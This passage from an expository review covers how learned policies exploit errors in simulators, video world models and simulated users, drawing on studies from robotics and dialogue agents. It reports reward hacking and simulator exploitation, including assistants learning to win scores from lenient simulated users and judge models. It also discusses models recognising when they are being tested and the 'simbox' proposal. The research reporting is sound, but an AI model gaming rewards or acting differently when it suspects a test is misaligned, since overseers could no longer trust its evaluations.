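Scores in the model fell with each increase in temperature, so Ha and Schmidhuber could not use them to choose a temperature and had to test the controllers in the game. The table seems to cover one controller per temperature, so it is good evidence that 0.10 is too low but not that 1.15 is better than 1.00 in general.

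### Ensembles

Raising the sampling temperature makes the whole model noisier, including the parts that were already accurate. An *ensemble*, which is several networks trained on different random samples of the same recordings, adds variety mainly where the model is likely to be wrong. In the heated house, the log contained no night with the boiler off. Five networks trained on that log would agree about an ordinary evening, but they might predict five different indoor temperatures for the morning after a night without the boiler.

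When a world model is an ensemble of networks, the program can pick one at random to predict each step of a rollout. A policy that relies on one network's mistake then loses its advantage whenever another network makes the prediction. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) cites four earlier studies in which ensembles kept policies from exploiting a model's errors. An ensemble protects less against errors that all its networks share, which can occur because the networks learn from the same recordings.

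### Short rollouts

Janner and colleagues added a second precaution, which was to keep the rollouts short. They first worked out how far a model's score can be trusted:

real score ≥ model score − [2γr(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4rε_π/(1 − γ)]

r is the largest possible reward per step, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. ε_m is the model's error per step on the recorded data, and ε_π measures how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. Both ε_m and ε_π range from 0 to 1.

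With typical values, the guarantee is useless. If γ is 0.99, the model's error is 0.01, and the policy hasn't changed, the amount to subtract is 198r, but the highest possible score is only 100r. The amount is so large because the denominator contains a squared term, which accounts for errors building up over a long rollout.

The group therefore started each rollout from a state that had really occurred and let the model run for only a few steps. Even then, the best rollout length under a strict version of the formula was zero steps, which meant not using the model at all. This version assumed that the model's error would grow very quickly as the policy changed. The researchers measured this growth and found that it was slower when the model had learned from more data. With realistic values in the formula, a short rollout was worth using.

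The physics engine MuJoCo served as the real world in tests of the method. On Hopper, a one-legged robot whose runs last 1,000 steps, gradually lengthening the model rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training worked best. Using a single step throughout kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse policies, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for the policy to learn effectively. On a four-legged robot, the method scored as well after 300,000 steps in MuJoCo as a leading model-free method did after 3 million.

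Janner and colleagues also tested directly for exploitation by running a trained Hopper policy in both the model and MuJoCo. The two scores rose together. On the other tasks, the model's scores tended to be too low, the opposite of what exploitation would produce.

This is strong evidence that the whole method works, but weaker evidence that each part helps. The group compared different rollout lengths but not different ensembles. The method also kept collecting new data with the latest policy and retraining the model on it, which would expose many exploits by itself. Hopper's state is also a short list of joint positions and speeds, which is much easier to predict than a camera image.

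### Penalties for uncertainty

Sometimes researchers have a fixed set of recordings and cannot collect more. A common precaution is then to subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ · u(s, a)

u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's uncertainty, such as the disagreement within an ensemble, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the heated house, leaving the boiler off all night might look like a cheap option to one network. The disagreement about the next morning would make it unattractive. MOPO, a method from 2020, works in roughly this way, and Wang and colleagues list it among the standard ways to control exploitation.

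Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) write in *RENEW* that uncertainty penalties are effective in some settings but discourage a policy from trying anything new. The transferability approach that Mouret's group used on walking robots had the same drawback. A penalty also fails when the model is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low.

### The box that teleported

By 2026, researchers were training policies for real robots inside models that predicted what the robot's camera would show. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues did this with three robots in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026). One, a Unitree G1 humanoid, had to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. The robot's world model had 1.4 billion parameters and learned from 16.5 hours of recordings of the robot handling objects without a fixed task.

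In the learned model, the policy found ways to get the box without grasping it. In one, the hand moved into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grip. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it. The model had presumably learned that a hand in a lifting pose usually holds a box, because its training data contained too few empty hands in that pose.

The researchers then ran these policies on the real robot and recorded what happened. They trained the model further on the old and new recordings, then resumed training policies. They repeated this seven times and collected a total of 4.4 hours of new data. When they replayed the two tricks in the retrained model, neither worked. People also explored the model with a virtual-reality headset to find other weak spots.

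Ha and Schmidhuber had suggested a loop like this in 2018 for tasks too hard for a single round of data collection. The policy exposes the model's errors by exploiting them, much as Sims's creatures had exposed the bugs in his physics. Sims could fix a bug by correcting an equation, but a neural network has no line of code to correct, so fixing its errors takes more data.

These are the numbers of successes in ten trials on each real robot:

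| How the policy learned | Arm: push a T-shaped block into place | Four-legged robot: push a cube into a goal | Humanoid: lift the box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The group's method, in a large world model | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, in the same model | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| The group's method, in a small world model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitating demonstrations | – | 6 | 7 |

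The four-legged robot trained by imitation never pushed the cube into the goal, so it got credit only for bringing the cube close. On the humanoid, eight successes against seven is no real difference. The comparison also doesn't include a policy trained in the unpatched model, so it can't show how much the patching helped.

The small model failed much more clearly, with no successes in 30 trials. In its predictions for the four-legged robot, cubes kept appearing from nowhere. On the humanoid's task, the researchers had each model predict the same recorded runs eight times. The small model's predictions differed from each other only about a quarter as much as they differed from reality, compared with two thirds as much for the large model. The researchers call the small model "confidently wrong". A penalty based on how much its predictions differed from each other would have been far too weak.

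A good model was not enough by itself either, as the PPO row shows. In one version of the cube task, PPO hacked the reward, like the boat circling in its lagoon. It learned to approach the cube and back away repeatedly because each approach earned a small reward.

### Models that predict too much success

Many video models show a gripper picking up a cup even when it should miss by a centimetre. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found this error in Cosmos-Predict 2, a video model from NVIDIA. *Physical AI* had warned of this bias in models trained mostly on successes, so the group added near misses to its training data, about 50 for each task along with 50 successes. On one real task, the model's video then showed the right outcome, success or failure, in 90% of test runs, compared with 54% without the near misses.

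The group used the model to improve a vision-language-action model. They first trained this policy on demonstrations, then let it practise in the world model. After that they ran it on the real arm, added those runs to the world model's training data, and repeated the practice from the original policy. Each figure comes from 30 real attempts:

| Task | Before practice in the model | After the first round | After the second round |
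| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put a cup on a plate | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Push a cube into a dustpan | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

After the first round, the policy had wrongly learned to move in front of the cube, because the model mispredicted what would happen next. The new recordings corrected this. The second round added only four successes in 30 on each task, which could be chance, but the rise on the cup task over both rounds, from 4 successes to 15, is hard to explain by chance.

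Liu and colleagues also ran the method with an ordinary simulator, LIBERO, as the target, which allowed a comparison between practice in the world model and practice in the target itself. On six tasks, practice in the world model raised the average success rate from 83% to 96%. Policies that practised directly in LIBERO reached almost 99%, though that figure covers more tasks. For these fairly short tasks, practice in the world model was nearly as useful as practice in LIBERO.

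### Learning from a robot's own play

Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) collected failures for *PlayWorld* by leaving a robot arm to play. A language model that can read images proposed small tasks from images of the table, such as stacking one block on another, and a general-purpose robot policy attempted them, often clumsily. If an object drifted out of reach, the system had the arm bring it back. The arm could run for up to eight hours without supervision, including overnight, and the group collected 30 hours of slips, collisions and missed grasps.

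With six hours of data each, a model trained on this play still predicted missed grasps more accurately than one trained on human demonstrations, though the two differed little on successful runs. Variety alone doesn't explain the advantage, because a model trained on people playing freely with the objects was the worst at predicting how well policies would do, perhaps because people don't make the same mistakes as robot policies.

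The group then used the models to further train policies that had learned from no more than ten demonstrations. Practice in the play-trained model raised real success rates by up to 65%. The arm learned to recover from bad starts, for example by scooping up an object it could not grip directly. In the model trained on demonstrations, the policies began to exploit failures that the model misclassified as successes, and their real success rate fell.

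Exploiting the model did not always hurt real performance. In several runs, a policy worked well on the real arm even though it had learned movements that made no sense outside the model. Yin and colleagues suggest that it never met the situations in which it would have used those movements. But with long practice, even in the good model, real success eventually declined while scores in the model kept rising, so they recommend testing on the real robot during training and stopping early. They also found that some randomness in the predictions made policies more robust, which fits the temperature results from *Doom*.

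### Repairing a model without new recordings

Researchers can't always run a bad policy on a real robot to see what happens. With a car, for example, it could kill someone. Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose instead showing people two imagined rollouts and asking which is more realistic. Most people can't drive a robot arm well, but they can tell that a solid object shouldn't pass through a wall.

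For a rollout σ, let ℓ(σ) be the sum of log p(s′ | s, a) over its steps, so that ℓ is high if the model considers the rollout likely. The method assumes that a person prefers the first of two rollouts with probability

P(σ₁ over σ₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ(σ₁) − ℓ(σ₂)))

and adjusts the model until its probabilities fit the answers. If people keep rejecting rollouts that pass through walls, the model makes those rollouts less likely.

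The wording of the question matters because a person asked which rollout does the task better might choose the one that takes a short cut through the wall, and that answer would make the error worse.

Each comparison carries very little information. A model learning a simple puzzle or maze from scratch needed about a million comparisons to match its performance with 1,000 recorded steps. RENEW therefore starts with a trained model and collects comparisons mainly for situations where an ensemble's predictions differ. In mazes of 10 by 10 cells, 1,600 comparisons chosen this way raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while 1,600 from randomly chosen situations raised it to 93.2%.

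In these tests, the answers came from a program that knew the true rules and made no mistakes, rather than from people. The group measured how accurate the models became but did not train policies in them to see whether exploitation stopped. It may never stop completely, since the group cites a proof that an imperfect model can practically always be exploited. The method is still only a promising idea for real robots.

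### Video models as test benches

A lab can also use a world model only to compare finished policies, as navigation researchers do with the Habitat simulator. The model doesn't need to be as accurate for this, because the policies aren't learning from it and so can't adapt to its errors.

Yin and colleagues compared real and simulated success rates for 18 policies of widely varying quality, running each 20 times on the real arm and 50 times in the play-trained world model. The correlation was 0.88. For several policies, the model also predicted roughly the right mix of failures, such as slips and missed grasps. Models trained on human data did worse, and tended to show a policy succeeding when it had failed on the real arm.

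In the largest project of this kind, *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model at NVIDIA on about 44,000 hours of first-person video that people had filmed at home and at work. Such videos don't come with a record of the actions, so the group trained a second network to compress the change between two frames into 32 numbers, which they used in place of an action. The model then learned what a particular robot's commands do from a smaller set of robot recordings. Twelve volunteers compared its predictions for unfamiliar scenes with those of the same kind of model trained without the human video, and judged the larger version of DreamDojo more physically correct 73.5% of the time.

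Gao and colleagues tested whether DreamDojo could evaluate policies, using a long task in which an AgiBot robot packs fruit. Atoms Frontier's *Randomize, Identify, or Dream* (2026), a newsletter article, gives the correlation between simulated and real success rates as 0.995. It also reports that real success rose by 17% when a robot tried out its actions in the model before moving. Because the 0.995 comes from a single task, the 0.88 from *PlayWorld*, which covers several tasks and two kinds of policy, is probably a better guide to what a lab can expect with a new task.

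Video models are still slow. A fast version of DreamDojo produces about 11 frames a second on one high-end graphics chip, roughly the speed of the real robot, whereas ANYmal's simulator ran far faster than real time on a desktop computer. Practice in Liu's model took 25 to 35 hours per task, though nobody had to reset the objects. Errors also build up over long runs. After about 300 frames, Liu's videos became too blurry to show whether the robot had succeeded, so the group left out the longest tasks.

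## Simulated users, from telephone systems to language-model agents

A conversational system has to work with people, but training it on real conversations is slow and expensive. Since the late 1990s, researchers have often trained such systems on *user simulators*, programs that play the caller or customer. Early simulators were tables of probabilities, and most recent ones are language models. Like the video models that predict a robot's camera images, user simulators can make errors that a policy learns to rely on.

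### Why telephone systems needed simulated callers

A telephone booking system has to decide what to say next. Suppose it recognizes a caller's destination as New York but may be wrong. It can ask whether New York is correct, which is called explicit confirmation and takes an extra turn. Or it can ask what day she wants to fly to New York. This is called implicit confirmation, and it saves time but makes a mistake harder to fix.

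*A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) describes how designers wrote a few dialogue strategies by hand and tried them on people, usually needing many callers to tell which was better. Reinforcement learning could compare far more strategies, but recorded calls contain only people's replies to existing systems, and the best strategy might not appear in any of them. Researchers therefore fitted a user simulator to the recordings and trained the system on it.

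### Three simulated callers

At first, researchers usually tested a strategy on the same simulator that had trained it. Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, checked whether this was misleading. They fitted three well-known simulators to the same 697 calls, in which 97 people had spoken to four booking systems:

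- The *bigram* model chose a reply by looking only at what the system had just done, and used the frequencies in the recordings.
- The *Levin* model allowed only sensible pairs of question and answer. A caller asked for a destination would give it with a certain probability, and might add other details.
- The *Pietquin* model added a simple goal, memory and level of satisfaction, so that the caller acted more consistently.

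The system needed four facts: the two cities, the date and the time. Each could be unknown, known or confirmed, which gives 81 possible situations. In each turn the system could request, implicitly confirm, explicitly confirm or ignore each fact, or it could hang up, which gives 256 possible actions. During training it lost a point for every turn and gained 20 for a completed booking.

The group awarded 25 points for each fact the system obtained and 25 more for confirming it, then subtracted one point per turn, so a perfect call would score just under 200. The best hand-written system had averaged 108.2 in the recorded calls. The strategy trained on the bigram model scored 129.9 on that model, and the other two scored even higher on the models they were trained on, so by the usual standard all three beat the best hand-written system.

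When the group tested the bigram strategy on the Pietquin model, its score fell to 62.9. But on the bigram model, the Levin and Pietquin strategies did about as well as the bigram strategy.

The bigram strategy had learned to confirm details implicitly, for example by mentioning New York, without asking a question. Callers in the recordings had sometimes spoken after turns that included such a remark, presumably because those turns often included a question too. The bigram model couldn't tell whether a turn included a question, so it replied either way. The other two models mostly stayed silent when there was no question, especially if the city was right, so the strategy wasted turn after turn waiting for an answer.

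All three strategies also opened every call by asking for all four facts at once. Real callers would probably answer badly or hang up, but none of the simulators allowed for this, so no cross-test could expose the problem. The hand-written systems requested only 24% to 43% of the missing facts in each situation, while the learned strategies requested more than 90%. Schatzmann's group thought the high scores came at least partly from unrealistically cooperative simulated callers.

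Because of the cost of testing the strategies on real callers, the group instead checked whether recorded calls that resembled a learned strategy had gone better than the rest. Resemblance to the Pietquin strategy had the strongest correlation with a good call, at 0.28, followed by the Levin strategy at 0.21. The bigram strategy's correlation, 0.16, was not statistically significant. This gives some support to the ranking, but it can't show whether asking four questions at once would have worked, since no recorded system did that.

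Other researchers also used the cross-test. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) used it on the reasoning that a policy that does well on every simulator will probably do well with people. *DuetSim* (2024) found a similar asymmetry with a simulator built from language models. A system trained on DuetSim and tested on an older simulator did much better than one trained on the older simulator and tested on DuetSim. But DuetSim was also harder to satisfy, and even systems trained on it scored lower on it than systems trained and tested on the older one. A policy may transfer well from a hard simulator to an easy one whether or not the hard one resembles people, so the asymmetry alone is weak evidence of realism.

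### Language models as customers

A researcher can create a simulated user by giving a language model a paragraph of instructions. Many tests of AI agents now work this way, including tau-bench, a widely used test of customer service. The agent is a language model that can look up and change a company's records. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions, for example to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches. At the end, a program checks whether the company's database is in the correct state. Tau-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

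Companies train these models to be helpful and clear, but many customers are not. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured the difference by having 451 people in the United States play the customer. Three different people did each of the 165 tasks. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

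These are the shares of customer messages with certain features, for people and for one typical simulator:

| Message | People | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contains "please", "thanks" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changes approach or suggests an alternative | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the person playing the customer typed only those, then typed a user ID and the ZIP code after the agent failed to find the account. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered the question in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, compared with eight for the person.

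The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. It succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. Zhou's group attributes the lower rates to these models' trouble following the task instructions, not to greater realism. One of the four sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

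To compare simulators, the group scored each feature of their behaviour by

similarity = 100 × 2·min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's figure and H is the human one. For very short messages, GPT-4o gets 100 × 2 × 1/30, or about 7. The group combined these scores with measures of how well success rates and opinions of the agent matched those of people. On the resulting index the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while one set of people compared with another scored 92.7. Models with better general abilities did not reliably score higher.

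A simulator can get people's manner wrong and still predict an agent's success rate fairly well. When the group sorted the tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rate with GPT-4o as the simulated user differed from its rate with people by 9.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.1 points between different sets of people. For a developer who only wants to know how often an agent will succeed, GPT-4o was nearly as good a guide as a new set of people. GPT-5.1, which had a better overall index, was off by 17.2 points.

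The simulators were worse at judging the experience. On a three-point scale, GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points more human-like than people did. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for task completion. The database check disagreed with people too. Of the conversations it marked as failures, people considered 70.6% successful, partly because the check may give no credit to an agent that correctly refuses a request.

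Asking the simulator to behave more like a person didn't work well here. On 50 tasks, the group told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Newer models may be even easier customers. In *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time with three leading models as customers. The paper compares this with 63.6% with people as customers, the same rate that Zhou's group measured for a GPT-5.2 agent. If Phan's group reused that number, some of the gap comes from the newer agent.

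### Four countries and two dialects

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether a simulator represents some people better than others. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, generally about 40 for each combination of age group and dialect or country. The Americans were either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Each participant did four of 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent.

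The group chose the 18 tasks by difficulty. They ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and picked three tasks that had succeeded in none of the five runs, three that had succeeded once, and so on up to five. Their measure of error is

error = Σ wᵢ |humanᵢ − simulatedᵢ|

where humanᵢ and simulatedᵢ are the success rates at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level.

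For all the Americans together, the error was 15.1 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded with simulated customers 60% of the time, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

| Participants | Agent's success | Error of simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
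| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The gap between the two American dialects remained after the group allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Because dialect and race coincided in this sample, the study can't separate their effects. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

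The result for the hardest tasks is less striking than it looks, because the simulated success rate there is zero by definition and people could not do worse. Some tasks probably also ended up in that category by bad luck, since a task that succeeds 20% of the time has a one in three chance of failing five times in a row. The overestimate on moderately hard tasks has no such built-in cause, but it is based on only three tasks. When the group reran the simulation with a less polite customer, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level.

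### Where the two studies disagree

Both groups found simulated customers too polite, but their results differ on how much such customers inflate an agent's overall success rate. In Zhou's study, most simulators raised the rate, by as much as 14 points. In Seshadri's, the agent's average success rate was only about 5 points higher with the simulator (50.0%) than with Americans (45.2%). With speakers of Standard American English it was 50.6%, so the simulator did not inflate the overall rate relative to that group. The errors went in both directions and partly cancelled out.

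The studies used different agents and tasks, and Zhou's 14 points comes from the most flattering of many simulators. The instructions may matter too. Seshadri's group had everyone begin by giving the customer's email address, which prevented the kind of identification trouble that slowed the person with the air purifier. This could also explain why they found simulated and human conversations similar in length and in words per turn, whereas Zhou's group found simulators too wordy.

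Neither study observed real customers. Seshadri's group examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. Some of the people had misunderstood their instructions or carried out only part of them. A real customer who wants to return a lamp is less likely to forget about it, so both studies may understate how well agents do with real customers.

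### Training assistants on simulated users

Inaccurate simulated users mislead developers when used for testing and change the assistant itself when used for training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant on different simulators and then had people use the copies. Schatzmann's group had found such a human trial too costly.

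All the simulators came from the same language model. In the simplest version, the group just told it to play a user with a certain goal. Another version had further training (*fine-tuning*) on messages real people had typed to ChatGPT's underlying models. The assistant talked to one simulator for up to five turns at a time, and two other language models gave each conversation a score, which was the reward.

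In the trial, 283 people worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement. At each turn, they saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side and chose the better one. The assistant trained on the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% of those with the assistant trained on the role-playing simulator.

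The group also tested the assistants on both simulators. The scores are out of 100:

| Assistant | With the role-playing simulator | With the fine-tuned simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained on the role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained on the fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 |

The asymmetry seen in 2005 appears again, this time with evidence that the policy that did better with an unfamiliar simulator was also better with people. But the middle row shows that cross-tests can mislead. Training on the role-playing simulator raised the score by 12 points even with the unfamiliar simulator, yet people noticed no improvement. The same two models scored the conversations in training and in these tests, so the assistant may have learned to produce whatever those models scored highly.

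Giving the role-playing simulator a personality, or starting it with a real person's first message, produced assistants that did better on a benchmark made from real conversations, but the fine-tuned simulator's assistants still did best. A larger model improved the fine-tuned simulator but made no significant difference to the role-playing one. Suh's group suspects that a larger model writes more fluently without becoming more typical of real users. The choice of simulator mattered most for creative writing and made no significant difference for mathematics or coding, where the answer depends little on the user. The group trained only one assistant per simulator for the human trial, so luck in training may account for some of the difference.

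Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, found a case where practice on a simulator made an assistant worse. They first derived a limit on the performance gap:

|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R · Σ (H − i) δᵢ, summed from i = 0 to H − 1

H is the number of turns, R is the largest possible reward per turn, and δᵢ measures how far the simulator's replies at turn i differ from a real user's. Early errors count more because they affect everything that follows. If δ is 0.1 at every turn, the limit on the gap is 1.5R for five turns and 5.5R for ten, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the limit.

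They then trained a small model to help with editing documents and solving mathematics problems. The editing score measures how closely the final text matches a target document, and the mathematics score is the percentage of correct answers:

| Training | Editing | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.2 | 82.3 |
| Recorded conversations | 33.8 | 85.0 |
| Role-playing simulator | 26.1 | 89.3 |
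| Fine-tuned simulator | 34.6 | 91.5 |

Wang's group observed that role-playing simulators tend to accept bad work or give away the answer. They call the result reward hacking, but simulator exploitation is the better term because a real user would have rejected the bad edits. The harm was smaller in mathematics, as in Suh's experiment. The fine-tuned simulator had learned from conversations produced by a much larger language model, not by people, and the tests also used simulated users. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of simulator can reverse the effect of training, but it does not show which version people would prefer.

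Phan's group built a deliberately awkward simulated user, MIMESIS. They trained it on human conversations in which people had also reported what they were thinking, and rewarded 13 kinds of realistic behaviour, such as not mentioning a requirement, gradually changing the goal or failing to answer a clarifying question. Agents trained with MIMESIS did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user on all nine simulators that were new to both groups. After Suh's result, this is encouraging, but it does not replace a trial with people.

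### Simulated software

Agents also practise on imitations of the software they will use. A real website is slow to run thousands of times and hard to reset, and some actions, such as deleting an item, can't be undone. Instead, a language model can read the agent's action and write what the website would have shown.

Simulating web pages has produced better results than simulating users. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DreamGym, a system in which a language model predicts the next page as a short text description and decides whether the agent has succeeded. The model learned from recorded sessions and looks up similar past steps before each prediction, which reduces invented details. It also generates new tasks that are difficult for the current agent.

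The group tested the trained agents in the actual test environments. On WebArena, a set of working websites that is poorly suited to reinforcement learning, the agents did over 30% better than those trained by any other method the group tried. In environments where ordinary reinforcement learning was possible but expensive, agents trained only in DreamGym matched those trained that way. Agents that started in DreamGym and finished in the real environment did over 40% better than agents trained only in the real one, and used less than a tenth as much real data.

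*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) introduced Simia-RL, a method in which a language model simulates software without access to the original. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), agents trained this way outperformed agents trained on the real software in OfficeBench, a test of office tasks. The survey suggests that the simulated software responded more consistently and was easier to explore. It also describes a recurring failure in which an agent reaches situations the simulator never learned about, and the simulator's responses drift away from what real software would do.

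Software is probably easier to imitate than people because it follows written rules, and a researcher can check a prediction by running the program. *EnvSimBench* (2026) measures how accurately language models predict a tool's response when given the tool's code and current state. It cautions that good results on this test may not carry over to software with unstated rules.

Another option is to simulate only the customer. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), a real database runs every command and blocks any that break the company's rules. The reward depends on whether the database ends up in the right state, so an agent can't earn it just by persuading a lenient customer that the job is done. The customer is still a language model, and its errors can affect what the agent learns about talking to people.

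### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently in a simulated test than in real use if it can tell the two apart. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) that the model remarked on possibly being tested in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor.

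Simulated customers are distinguishable from people. In the 2026 tests by Zhou and colleagues, 59% of GPT-5-mini's messages contained a long dash, compared with 1.7% of people's messages on the same tasks. The group did not measure whether the agents detected the difference.

Jacob Cannell proposed a more radical test in a 2022 essay, *LOVE in a Simbox Is All You Need*. Developers would raise human-like AIs in sealed simulated worlds, or "simboxes", whose inhabitants know nothing about computers or the outside world. The AIs would have no reason to suspect a test, so their behaviour would be sincere. Developers could watch whether the AIs came to care about others, discard the designs that failed and try again, without risk to anyone outside.

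The plan depends on the AIs not knowing that they are in a simulation. This is hard to arrange for today's language models because they learn from text that often discusses computers, simulations and AI tests. Even if the AIs stay ignorant during training, they have to learn about the real world before they can do useful work there. They would then discover that their old world was a simulation and that they have new options. This is a severe distribution shift, and kindness among simulated villagers may not predict what the AIs do after it.

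## What the cases share, and where they differ

A simple example shows what many of these failures have in common. Suppose a walking robot's controller sets only the length of its stride, x. The simulator leaves out slipping and computes a speed of 2x. On a real floor, long strides slip, and the true speed is x(2 − x).

| Stride | Simulated speed | True speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
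| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | −3 |

At a stride of 0.1, the simulated and real speeds differ by only about 5%, so an engineer who checks the simulator with short steps will probably trust it. Up to a stride of 1, practice in the simulator also makes the real robot faster. Beyond that, every gain in the simulated score slows the real robot, and at a stride of 3 it slides backwards. The learning algorithm works correctly throughout, because it is designed to raise the simulated score.

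The simulator's error in this example is 2x − x(2 − x) = x², so it is largest for the strides that score best in simulation. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, reports that the Paris group with the four-legged robot suspected this pattern is common.

### The best of a thousand

A score can also be too high by luck. Suppose an engineer tests 1,000 controllers that are all equally good, and each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Most scores will be within 10 points of the truth, but the highest will be about 32 points too high on average. With 10 controllers, the highest score would be about 15 points too high on average, and with a million, about 49.

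This effect is called selection bias or, in decision analysis, the *optimizer's curse*. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, give the average amount by which the chosen option falls short of its estimate when someone picks the highest of three estimates, each with a standard error of 1. The shortfall is 0.85 if the options are equally good, 0.54 if their true values are 1 apart, and only 0.07 if they are 3 apart, because the best option then nearly always has the highest estimate. The original paper gave the middle figure as 0.22 because of an error in its simulation.

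When all the controllers are equally good, this bias makes the engineer expect too much but doesn't lead to a bad choice. The engineer can choose badly when the simulator is less accurate for some controllers than for others. Suppose 500 controllers have scores with a standard deviation of 2. Another 500, which move in ways the simulator handles badly, are truly 10 points worse, but their scores have a standard deviation of 10. The highest score in the better group will be about 16 points above the worse group's true level, while the highest score in the worse group will be about 30 points above it. The engineer will almost certainly pick one of the worse controllers. A policy that trains in a learned world model faces a similar problem, because the model is accurate where it has many recordings and erratic elsewhere.

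Retesting the winner in the simulator with new random errors will show whether its score was lucky, but it won't reveal missing physics, because a simulator that doesn't model slipping leaves it out of every test.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, gave the bias a formula for training with domain randomization. Let J(θ, ξ) be the score of a policy with settings θ in a simulator with physical properties ξ, such as masses and friction. Training can use only n randomly drawn versions of the simulator, so it maximizes their average:

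Ĵ_n(θ) = (1/n) Σ J(θ, ξᵢ)

The *simulation optimization bias* is

b = E[max_θ Ĵ_n(θ)] − max_θ E[J(θ, ξ)]

The bias is the best score that training can reach on n sampled versions of the simulator, averaged over all the ways of drawing them, minus the best average score that any single policy could reach over every possible version. It is never negative. A policy fixed in advance scores too high on some draws and too low on others, and these errors cancel out on average. Choosing the best policy after seeing each draw can raise the score on that draw but never lower it.

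Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a person in a catapult who is on either Mars or Venus, without knowing which, and wants to be thrown as low as possible. The person sets the spring after practising on 30 random draws of the two planets. One planet usually comes up a little too often, so the spring ends up slightly too well suited to it. With the numbers they chose, the bias was about 0.9 metres, and it shrinks as the number of draws grows.

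Researchers trained policies for two real machines, one that rolls a ball to the centre of a tilting plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. Policies trained in a single version of the simulator, set to the manufacturer's values, failed in nearly every real trial. Policies trained on randomized versions mostly worked, although they had never used real data.

The formula assumes that the target is one of the versions the simulator could have drawn. If every version leaves out slipping, b can be zero and the robot will still slide backwards. *Assessing Transferability in Reinforcement Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a shorter paper by the same three researchers, points out that merely switching to another physics engine breaks the assumption, because engines treat properties such as friction differently. The researchers' learned policies did worse in a second engine set up to resemble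 the first as closely as possible, though randomization reduced the drop in performance.

### A controller that is optimal and fragile

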